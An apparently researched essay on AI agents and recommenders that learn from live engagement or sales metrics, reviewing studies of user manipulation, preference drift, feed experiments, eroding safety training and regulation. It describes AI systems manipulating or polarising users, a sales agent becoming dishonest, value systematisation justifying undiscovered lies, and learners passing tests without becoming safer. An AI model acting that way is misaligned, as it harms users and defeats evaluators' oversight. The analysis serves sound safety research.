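In the example of the shop with the misleading message, the reward didn't account for refunds because it stopped at the sale. OpenAI described a similar problem with its April update in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The obvious remedy is a reward that covers a longer period.

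Optimizing for clicks over a longer period sometimes reduces clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A system rewarded only for the next click will choose that headline anyway, while one rewarded for a month of clicks may lose more than it gains by choosing it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored optimizing over longer periods partly to reduce clickbait, and that this succeeded.

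But a longer period also gives the agent time to profit from changing people. Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the reward function itself change. They write *R*θ for the reward as a person in mental state θ would judge it, where θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. A system that learns from live reactions then maximises

*R*θ₀ + *R*θ₁ + *R*θ₂ + …,

in which the person's current state judges each step. The agent can raise this sum with better actions or by moving the person into a state that gives higher scores.

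The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and conspiracy content at −100. A single exposure makes him a believer, and he then rates conspiracy content at 100.

| Steps that the reward covers | Total if the system leaves Bob alone | Total if it always shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
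| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Converting Bob loses the agent 110 points at the first step and gains it 90 at every later step, so it produces a net gain once the reward covers at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple settings in which a person can change only once. If the changed person would give a higher long-run average score than the agent could otherwise get, the highest-scoring policy over a long enough period is always to change the person.

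A horizon long enough to make clickbait unprofitable may also be long enough for the agent to profit from addiction. Carroll and colleagues present this as hypothetical and say that nobody knows whether real recommender systems find such strategies. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

Experiments with people suggest that return visits are a poor sign of benefit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 participants, some of whom used AI models that the researchers had adjusted to seek a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed these models less and less, while their attachment and their intention to seek AI companionship grew. There was no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. A system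 that rewards retention would count the growing desire to return as success, even if it measured retention over a longer period.

### Whose judgement should count

The designer could instead stop using the person's current judgement. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each has a serious flaw.

One option is to score everything by the preferences a person had at the start. The agent then gains nothing by converting Bob, but it also has a reason to prevent changes that a person might welcome. If a therapy patient initially approves of an unhealthy habit of thought, a chatbot trained on that approval will encourage it. Asking the person again later may not help, because someone the agent has already influenced may sincerely endorse the result.

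Another option is to let people judge at the end, when they know more, but this leaves the agent free to persuade them by any means beforehand. Ordinary training on human ratings is similar, since raters score an answer after reading it, by which point flattery or a confident tone may have influenced them.

The most cautious objective lets the agent act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no agent. For Bob, this rules out conspiracy content, but it would also rule out much useful advice, since almost any advice could displease some version of the person receiving it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a perfect definition exists, but they take some comfort that people help one another acceptably without one.

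### Objections

The simplest objection is that a learner may never find the incentive. Gradient descent passed the first unit test, and real feedback is much noisier than two random numbers. The effects may also be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether personalised messages are more persuasive. Some studies measured a gain of about three percentage points, while others found little or none.

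Small changes in user behavior are hard to detect with few users, which is a good reason to doubt that a small product will learn to manipulate anyone, but this is less reassuring for a large product. Suppose that 40% of users normally return the next day and a manipulative version raises this to 40.5%. By the standard sample-size formula, a company would need about 150,000 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025.

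There is also evidence of this incentive in real feedback. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect a wish to defer to someone else. The ratings also do not show that any model learned to exploit the pattern. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is probably present, but whether training on such ratings reveals it is a separate question.

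A second objection is that people often want to be influenced. Tutors and therapists exist to change how others think. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudge and wants more. If her preferences are given the same scores as Bob's, the two cases are mathematically identical. Most people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories, so the difference must lie in something the scores leave out. The example counts equally against banning all influence and against relying on a live metric to separate welcome influence from unwelcome influence.

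Human sellers face the same incentive, and society tolerates advertising, political campaigns and salespeople on commission. Companies were testing which messages persuade people long before they had chatbots, so automated learning did not create the problem. But a salesperson who misleads customers usually knows it, and can refuse or report an employer who demands it. When an algorithm selects for retention, manipulative behavior can spread without anyone intending or even noticing it. Unlike a salesperson's employer, the company can keep a complete record of what its agent said to every customer. The record is useful only if somebody decides which kinds of influence to look for, and Bob and Diana show that this decision cannot be based on the reward.

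## The case for testing a fixed version before release

Developers of language models usually decide before release which behaviour they will not accept, including which kinds of influence. They train the model to avoid it, testers look for it, and users then get the version that was tested. Many safety researchers want to keep this order. They would accept an agent that learns from its users if its behaviour can change only within set limits, if people can read what it has learned, or if every new version passes tests before users get it.

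### The last-mover advantage

A language model is trained in several rounds, and a later round can override an earlier one. The model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, some of it abusive or false. The developer then trains it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, and testers check the result. Because this safety work comes last, it can correct what the model learned earlier, which some safety researchers call the last-mover advantage.

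An agent that keeps learning from live metrics is still being trained after release, and the customer's incentives determine what that training rewards. Suppose a developer trains a sales agent not to exaggerate, and a shop then lets it learn from purchases. The new training rewards exaggerations that lead to sales and doesn't reward the agent for holding back, so the agent could become dishonest even if the shop never wanted that. Similarly, employees who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time.

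How far later updates move the agent depends on their size and on how durable its safety training is. The developer can also repeat the safety training. A company that updates its model every few hours, as Cursor does, could add a short round before each release, so that safety training again comes after the updates from live signals.

Continual learning also weakens the developer's control over what a model knows. Developers sometimes remove dangerous material, such as text on biological weapons, from a model's training data. A fixed model can still read such material during a session, but only as much as it can process at once, while a continual learner could build up the missing knowledge over months. A malicious user could supply the material piece by piece, which is harder to catch than a single file of training examples that a filter can inspect as a whole.

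### How an agent's goals might change

Researchers have found that training a language model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects too. They call this emergent misalignment. Before release, a developer can look for training tasks that have this effect and remove them, but an agent that keeps learning in live use trains on whatever tasks customers bring.

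An agent might also revise its goals by reasoning about them. Suppose a customer-service agent has learned to be honest and to keep refund costs low, and a customer asks a question whose honest answer would lead to a refund. The agent might settle the conflict by concluding that honesty matters only because it keeps customers loyal, so a lie that nobody will discover is acceptable. Safety researchers call this value systematisation, in which an agent comes to treat several values as special cases of a simpler one. People do it too, often with good results. A frozen model without a memory loses such a conclusion when the session ends, but a continual learner could keep it. If many copies share one memory or one set of weights, the conclusion could spread to all of them.

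This part of the argument is speculative. Researchers disagree about whether agents would question their basic goals, and today's language models are poor at learning from their own experience. But ordinary training on purchases could be enough to make the sales agent dishonest, even if it never questions its goals.

### Why test results expire

Once a deployed model learns from its users, the evaluators' report describes an earlier version of it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an assistant that refuses to help people break into computer networks. Some users reply that they are security professionals who need the information for authorised tests, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies users, it will refuse less and less often, even if nobody attacks it.

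The reward favors giving in even more than this suggests. Suppose that of 1,000 people who object to a refusal, 970 are honest and 30 want to commit a crime. If the assistant gives in, all 1,000 are satisfied, including the 30 criminals. The reward does not reflect any harm to the criminals' victims, because the victims do not rate the conversation.

Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model on new data, can already weaken its safety training. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026), the AI researcher Stephanie Chan cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets made models less safe. In another example, Jack Morris trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on a small collection of web text, and it reverted to behaving like a model trained only to predict text. Both cases involve deliberate training, so they show that safety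 training is fragile but not how quickly live use would erode it. Chan also notes that large models forget less than small ones, and that mixing in older data, as Netflix does, helps.

Evaluators could repeat their tests after every update, but Chan considers current methods too expensive for that. The cost would be greatest if each user had a separate model. Chan imagines half the world's adults having personal assistants that keep learning about their lives, which would mean testing billions of different models.

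Repeated tests can also lose their value. If the model learns from the test sessions, it may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a copy that is not learning. But a company that keeps releasing whichever version passes is still selecting for good test results, and some of the versions it selects may do well only on the tests. The outer loop in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues similarly selected learners with good scores, regardless of how they had achieved them.

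### Limits on what an agent can learn

Developers could limit how far updates can move the agent from the version that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests measuring this distance and starting a new evaluation when it gets too large. It also suggests that developers log what the model learned from use.

Some measures of an agent's distance from the tested version can miss dangerous changes. Suppose a developer measures the share of requests on which the current agent behaves differently from the tested one, and orders a new evaluation when that share reaches 1%. If one request in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, the agent could go from refusing all of these requests to answering all of them, and the measured share would rise by only 0.01%, a hundredth of the limit. The developer would need a separate, much stricter limit for dangerous requests, and would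 have to know in advance which requests those are.

Developers can also have the agent store what it learns as text. A sales agent's notes might include "customers buy more when I say stock is running out". A person or another model can read that note, identify the problem and delete it. If the agent stored the same lesson in its weights, it would take the form of tiny changes to millions of numbers. A filter can also check each note before the agent saves it.

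Storing what an agent learns as text also has drawbacks. A note can look harmless and still lead to bad behaviour, and nobody can read millions of notes without help from other models. Text files are also easier to copy than weights, so an agent trying to copy itself elsewhere would have less to move. Finally, language models struggle to use many connected facts that appear only in their context, so some researchers expect agents will need to change their weights to make real progress in fields such as mathematics or cancer research. If they are right, companies that insist on readable memory will be at a disadvantage.

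### Releasing tested snapshots

A company can also let a model learn freely in private and release only snapshots that have passed its tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, recommends a cycle of this kind. Engineers identify situations the robot cannot yet handle, collect experience of them and update the model offline. They then test it on new and old tasks, check it against safety constraints, and deploy it only if it meets criteria they set beforehand. Cursor follows the same pattern when it tests checkpoints, but much faster.

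Testing a fixed version before release protects only against problems the tests can detect. *ContinualDrive* (2026) examines models that plan a car's path and are updated from recorded driving, one type of traffic situation at a time. It puts each version through an open-loop test, which compares the planned path with what a human driver did in the recording. It also runs a closed-loop test, in which the model drives in a simulator and its decisions affect the situations it faces next.

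For a planner called PlanTF, the final updated model scored higher than the originally deployed one on the open-loop measure in half of the main runs, but every closed-loop score was lower. An engineer who tested only on recordings would therefore have approved many updates that made the car drive worse.

Another common measure, backward transfer, also missed the decline. It detects forgetting by comparing a model's performance on a situation just after learning it with its performance on the same situation at the end of training. On average, PlanTF was already worse than the deployed model just after learning each situation, so there was little later decline to detect. A company should therefore compare every update with the version its users have now, as well as with the previous update.

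### What the law requires

European and American rules let some products change after approval if the manufacturer describes the changes in advance. The EU's AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*) places many of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are parts of products already subject to safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. Others are stand-alone tools that can affect people's rights, such as software that selects job applicants or detects cheating in exams.

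Under Article 15 of the Act, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must design them to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a hiring tool that learns from which applicants get interviews ranks older applicants too low, recruiters interview fewer of them, and the next batch of data seems to confirm the ranking. The provider must also deal with any such feedback loop that still occurs.

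Under Article 43, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and must pass another after any substantial modification. Changes that result from continued learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined and documented them at the first assessment. The hiring tool's provider might declare that the importance of different kinds of work experience will vary, within stated limits on accuracy and on differences between age groups. A provider could hardly describe every way an unbounded learner might change, so the rule favours bounded updates. For most stand-alone systems, however, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

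These rules have little effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 15 and the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Both will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028. It did not postpone Article 43, but that article depends on the classification rules, so it has little to apply to until then. Most high-risk systems already on the market by those dates will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

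In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan when they apply to sell a product. The FDA (2024) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. A company whose software detects strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release the retrained version only if it misses no more strokes than before. The company can then make the changes that the plan covers without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*), though other changes may still need one.

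There is little experience with such plans. MedTech Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change in use. Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers did not use the plans, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

### Agents outside these rules

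Most agents that learn from revenue and engagement fall outside both sets of rules. The FDA's plans apply only to medical devices, and the EU's high-risk category does not generally include shops' sales agents, music and video recommenders, coding assistants, or pricing and advertising systems. Exceptions include systems that target job advertisements or set prices for life and health insurance. The 2026 amendment also clarifies that software is not a safety component if it is used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as convenience or performance optimisation. An agent that recommends songs in a car would not become high-risk merely because the car is a regulated product.

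Other laws still apply to these agents. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, whatever kind of system uses them, and consumer law covers misleading sales messages. But these rules only prohibit particular conduct and do not require a company to test each new version of a learning agent or to say in advance how it may change.

Extending the approval rules to general-purpose models would be difficult. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that the AI Act and California's SB 53 use the computing power used in training to help decide which models need stricter rules. That measure is less informative about a model that gains abilities in use. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. For example, a developer might train a model not to discriminate, a software company might adapt it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday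 use might then teach it to discriminate. The insurance agent caused the change but probably knows the least about how to prevent it.

### What freezing costs

A fixed model goes out of date. A coding assistant trained in January lacks information about a software library released in March, and it can repeat a mistake that users have corrected many times. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position*, much like Silver and Sutton, that this makes fixed agents a safety risk too. In the paper's simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a fixed controller eventually fails, while one that keeps learning continues to work.

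The paper's best commercial example is Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a system that continuously learns how to match drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft first ran experiments that switched back and forth between the old and new systems. It reported over $30 million in additional revenue a year and faster pickups. These figures appear to compare the two whole systems, so they do not show how much of the gain came from continual learning. Lyft's task also suits continual learning unusually well, because the company finds out within minutes whether a passenger got a ride and how long the wait was.

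Repairs can also be slower with a fixed model. Somebody has to notice a fault, prepare new training data, run the tests and approve a release, while a continual learner could start correcting the fault the same day. For serious faults, though, a company with fixed versions can go back to the previous one, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Testing before release also means testing without most of the real users. Developers can pay people to try the agent, replay old conversations or have another model play the customer. Replayed conversations have the same weakness as the open-loop driving tests, because they only show how people responded to an earlier agent. A simulated customer can respond to the new agent, but may be more patient or easier to persuade than a real one. The problem is worse for agents with long memories, because testers would have to invent months of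 believable history with each user.

Behdin and colleagues recommend constantly monitoring a learning agent and having a fallback policy that can take over if it misbehaves. Unlike the safety researchers, they would let the agent decide when to change, and they regard dependence on human intervention as a weakness of fixed policies. They also treat an agent's influence on its users' preferences as one more change for the agent to adapt to, while Carroll and colleagues see it as a possible harm.

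### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of learning from live metrics comes down to three questions of fact:

1. **Do live metrics track people's interests?** Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to feedback that can be trusted, but they count click-through rates and revenue as reliable. If people often regret what they clicked on or bought, an agent that learns faster from those numbers will serve them worse.
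2. **Do learning agents find harmful ways to raise these metrics in practice?** Simulations and proofs show that they can. Real feedback may be too noisy for an agent to discover such strategies, or the simplest way to earn more may be to improve the product.
3. **Can companies catch harm and undo it in time?** A bad update that users notice within an hour may do little damage before engineers reverse it. A slow change in what people believe or depend on could go unnoticed for months, and restoring an old version of the model would not restore the people who had used the new one.

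## Recommender systems: do engagement metrics track what users want?

Recommender systems offer the longest record on whether live metrics track people's interests. For years, social networks and video sites have ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. Researchers have since asked users what they think of such feeds and changed people's feeds at random to measure the effects.

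Engagement can fail as a reward in two ways. It may measure benefit poorly, because people click on things they would rather not have seen. It may also rise because the system has changed its users, as in the news app example. Field studies provide good evidence of the first problem, at least for political content. Much of the evidence for the second comes from simulations.

### Clicking without choosing

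*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest wants more chips or hopes somebody will take the bowl away.

Their model splits each user into two selves. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and in the model its preferences are what the user really wants. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability *p*, in which case the user carries on without deciding to. Otherwise system 2 decides. System 2 gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*. For each item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

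A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. In the second phase, system 1 keeps the user scrolling for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and brings nothing. This gives

items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

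If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all.

Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, and a company makes its feed steadily harder to put down without improving it.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
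| 0.92 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Each increase in moreishness up to 0.9 would lengthen visits in an A/B test. The next increase would make users quit, and the company would struggle to explain why, since its main metric had improved at every earlier step. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

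But visits can also get longer because the content has improved. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises to about 0.95, the average visit also lasts 19 items, but its benefit is 19 instead of 1. Even a company that wants only to help its users could not use the length of visits to tell these two cases apart. The two causes often occur together, since a funnier video is both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching. In the model, engagement and benefit then rise together for a while before they diverge.

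The model is probably too optimistic in assuming that users can predict how much they will get out of a visit, which implies that nobody keeps returning to an app that on average makes them worse off. It also leaves out addiction, in which past use changes what a person wants later. On the other hand, it assumes that the reflective self is always right. Someone who plans to watch documentaries and ends up watching comedies may enjoy comedies more.

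### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether engagement matches what people say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking had picked for them. The researchers also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets, shown in random order, including how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

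The ranked feed showed angrier tweets than the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much tweets differ). Its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 SD each, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. Users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (0.18 SD). Milli and colleagues cite internal Twitter experiments in which people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. For politics, then, the ranking favored tweets that held people's attention over tweets they said they wanted. This did not happen for tweets as a whole, so the same metric can work well for one kind of content and badly for another.

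Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings partly on whether users come back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Evidently, testing for return visits had not removed the material that upset people.

One possible remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about twenty. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side. Stated preferences are therefore also a proxy, and ranking by them could give people an even more one-sided feed. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favor of the less hostile one largely avoided this problem in the simulation. Results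 might differ on a real platform, which would have far more than twenty tweets to choose from.

The audit captured each feed only once, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also measured people's feelings immediately after they read each tweet, and those feelings may not last. Researchers can only measure lasting effects by changing people's feeds and checking the results later.

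### Experiments on live feeds

In January 2018 Facebook changed its metric to favour posts that prompted what it called "meaningful social interactions", giving comments and reshares much more weight than likes. It wanted to show people more from friends and family and less that they would scroll past passively. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that Facebook's researchers had found the change rewarded outrage. Some European political parties had told the company that they were posting more negative material because of it. A comment is better evidence than a click that a post mattered to someone, but people also comment when they are angry.

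This case also shows a weakness of most feed experiments. If researchers alter the feeds of only a few thousand people, politicians and publishers have no reason to change what they post, so the experiment doesn't measure that part of the effect.

Many of the experiments that followed found no effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Facebook's parent company, Meta, replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. In other trials, they removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes detectably affected political polarisation. But people used the platforms less with the chronological feed, so the ranking was clearly increasing engagement, apparently without making users more hostile to the other party.

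*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested new kinds of ranking in a longer experiment. Over the six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 Americans used a browser extension that showed them Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) with either the platform's usual ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved curious, compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down. Another added articles from 95 credible news sources of varied political leanings.

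The researchers had planned in advance to pool the five alternatives. When pooled, they narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth. However, the effect on the broader index of polarisation was only 0.03 SD.

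The effect on engagement depended on the platform. Participants spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. A less divisive feed therefore does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform, and X's own ranking was not maximising the time these participants spent there. But participants reported slightly worse experiences, and the experiment found no effect on their well-being or their knowledge of the news. A company that replaced engagement with a reward for lower polarisation might therefore make users like its service a little less. The extension worked only on computers, so participants who also used their phones still saw the normal feeds there, which probably made all of these effects smaller.

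In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the ranking X used in the summer of 2023. They paid users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 SD but had no significant effect on well-being, polarisation or party identification. If engagement measured benefit well, we might expect some gain in well-being, although seven weeks on a different feed may be too small a change to affect life satisfaction.

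Some experiments have found that changing how posts are ranked affects polarisation. Stray and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Piccardi and others that moved polarising posts down people's X feeds for ten days and narrowed the gap between the parties by 2.1 points. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that reward engagement made audiences more polarised and led them to more extreme content. The effect seems to depend on what replaces the usual ranking. Chronological order leaves many hostile posts in the feed, while Piccardi's change targeted them directly.

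### How interests could run away

In Kleinberg's model, users have fixed tastes, even if their clicks reveal them poorly. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose tastes change. The user's interest in each item is a number, positive for liking and negative for disliking, and a higher number makes a click more likely. Typically, clicking an item raises the user's interest in it slightly, and passing over it lowers that interest by the same amount.

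Suppose someone's interest in gardening videos is 1. The model's formula for the chance of a click is 1/(1 + *e*^(−interest)), which here gives 73%, so each gardening video the system shows is more likely to raise the person's interest than to lower it. The chance of a click grows with interest, reaching 95% at an interest of 3. Someone who starts at −1 tends to dislike gardening videos more and more. At exactly 0, interest is equally likely to rise or fall, but a few chance clicks are enough to make a further rise more likely.

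Jiang and colleagues prove that this happens in a wide class of models. Suppose a system shows a user the same item indefinitely. If interest above some threshold always has some chance of rising, and interest below it always has some chance of falling, then interest will at some point move arbitrarily far from where it began, though it may come back. If the steps are also limited in size, and the average push at both extremes is outward by more than some minimum amount, interest goes to plus or minus infinity and does not return. They call this degeneracy. The conditions are mathematically mild, but the last one assumes that a strong interest keeps reinforcing itself, which is not true of someone who gets bored of gardening videos after the first fifty.

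The researchers then simulated five recommenders. Each had 100 items and showed the user five at a time for 5,000 steps. The table ranks the recommenders by how fast the user's interests moved away from their starting point, averaged over 30 runs.

| Drift | Recommender | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | Optimal oracle | Knows how strongly a click on each item reinforces interest, and shows the five strongest |
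| 2nd | Oracle | Knows the user's current interests exactly, and shows the five highest |
| 3rd | Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item, and shows the five highest draws |
| 4th | UCB (upper confidence bound) | Tries every new item first, then favours items with a high click rate or few showings so far |
| Slowest | Random | Picks any five |

With every recommender except the random one, the user's strongest interests and the items on display soon narrowed to the same five or so.

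The ordinary oracle is a perfect version of what recommendation companies try to build, and it caused faster drift than either of the bandits, which had to learn from clicks. Better predictions can therefore speed up drift, because they let the system keep showing people what they already like most. The ordinary oracle does not plan ahead or consider what it could gain from changing the user, so hiding the incentive to cause auto-induced distributional shift, as Krueger and colleagues tried to do, would not stop it from causing drift. The optimal oracle maximises clicks over the long run, which in this model is the same as changing the user as fast as possible.

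When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the oracle's estimates, interests drifted faster, because the noise led the oracle to recommend items that reinforced themselves more strongly than those it had initially ranked highest. Adding more noise slowed the drift again.

A steady supply of new items worked better. If the catalogue grows in proportion to the number of recommendations, the system can limit how often it shows each item, and so how much each item can change a user. In the simulation, proportional growth stopped the drift under Thompson sampling. Slower growth was enough for random choice and, apart from a slight upward trend, for UCB. Drift continued under both oracles at every growth rate tested. The remedy may also help less in practice, because Jiang and colleagues let an "item" stand for a whole category. A video site gets new conspiracy videos every day, but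 they all feed the same interest.

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) reaches a more hopeful result with a similar model, in which people's tastes move towards things they like and away from things they dislike. A recommender can easily get high ratings from such people by picking any item a person mildly likes and recommending it repeatedly until they love it. The ratings would keep improving even though the system had learned almost nothing about the person. But Dean and Morgenstern also design a recommender that mixes items in proportions that keep a person's tastes roughly where they started, provided the catalogue is varied enough. A designer who cares about drift can therefore limit it even if recommendations shape tastes, but a system that learns only from ratings isn't rewarded for doing so.

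### Recommenders that learn to shift tastes

The oracle in Jiang's simulation changed people as a side effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans asked whether a recommender would learn to change people in order to get more clicks, which they call user tampering. By their definition, a policy exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations had no effect on what people like. Nobody can run this test on real users, but the definition is useful because it does not require the system to intend anything.

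In their simulation, an agent recommends 30 articles to each reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. A strongly left-wing reader starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing reader gets an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side rises, to a maximum of 75%.

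The agent learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist articles and articles from the reader's own side to infer the reader's politics. It then showed mainly articles from the opposing side, which the reader rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed articles from the reader's own side, which the reader was now much more likely to click on. It used the same strategy on readers who were not in its training, but not on the centrist reader, whom opposing articles could not polarise.

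This increases total clicks if, for example, each opposing article raises the reader's chance of clicking on a left-wing article by a tenth of its current value. Seven opposing articles then raise the strongly left-wing reader's chance from 40% to the maximum of 75%. The agent loses about two clicks by showing these articles instead of left-wing ones, but the reader then clicks on about 11 of the next 15 left-wing articles instead of 6.

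But the gain over a simpler strategy was small. A recommender that chose at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the source that had done best, performed about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the agent kept learning to polarise people when an alternative was nearly as good. The comparison is imperfect because the random phase also shows some opposing articles and so polarises readers by accident. Still, it suggests that a company might be able to rule out the deliberate strategy with little loss in performance.

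All of this depends on the simulation's rule that opposing articles polarise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on studies of social media users, but they implemented it in a simple form and call the result highly abstracted. Newer evidence is less clear. In an experiment by Stray and colleagues, adding news from across the political spectrum reduced polarisation. Perhaps a sober article from the other side affects people differently from a hostile post.

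### Predicting and penalising the shift

If a company could predict how a recommender would change people, it could reject the recommender before release. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model learns how tastes respond to recommendations and can then simulate how a new recommender would change the same people's tastes.

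The harder problem is deciding which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining a bad change by using two reference points that they consider fairly safe: the tastes a person had at the start and the tastes the person would have developed with a feed of random items. They estimate how much the person would have valued the recommended items with each set of tastes. If a recommender does well only by the tastes that it produced itself, something may be wrong. During training, they include both scores in the reward, so the recommender gets less reward if it moves people too far from either reference point.

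They tested this on simulated users with two recommenders, a short-sighted one that considered only the next choice and a long-term one trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives total scores per user.

| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By original tastes | By tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
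| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting almost all users' tastes to the same point, where their choices were easier to predict. Judged by users' original tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalised version, a loss few companies would willingly accept, although Carroll and colleagues call it slight. Compared with the short-sighted recommender, the loss was only about 8%.

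These scores used the true rules by which the simulated users changed, which no company would have for real people. With the learned model, the scores were less accurate but still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. However, the estimated total score for the manipulative recommender was 8.91, above the true figure of 6.33, so a company that set a fixed pass mark might approve a recommender that should fail.

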